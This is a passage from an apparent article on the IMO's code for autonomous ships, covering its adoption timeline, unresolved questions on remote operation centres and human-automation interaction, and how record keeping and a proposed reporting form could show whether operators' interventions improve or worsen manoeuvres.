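- **By 1 July 2030:** IMO expects to adopt it.
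- **1 January 2032:** the mandatory code enters into force.

The committee left some of the most relevant questions to be settled during this period. It postponed considering Saudi Arabia's proposal to add provisions on how people and automation interact. One delegation objected that there was too little experience to decide whether a remote operation centre could count as part of the bridge. The adopted text leaves that decision to each flag state.

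The data needed to answer these questions should exist. Under the Code, ships should keep records for at least 30 days, detailed enough to reconstruct what the operators and the software did. Flag states and accident investigators can ask for these records, but nobody has to publish them or count the interventions. Thirty days is enough after a collision, when investigators know what to look for, but too short for studying rare mistakes unless somebody saves the relevant encounters as they happen.

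Japan proposed a standard form for reporting experience to IMO, and the industry group One Sea asked for standardised data. If the form records every manoeuvre that an operator stopped, what the operator did instead and how both would have turned out, IMO will have evidence on supervision before it writes the binding rules. A form limited to accidents and technical failures would miss the most common result of an operator's mistake, which is that a slightly worse manoeuvre replaces a good one.
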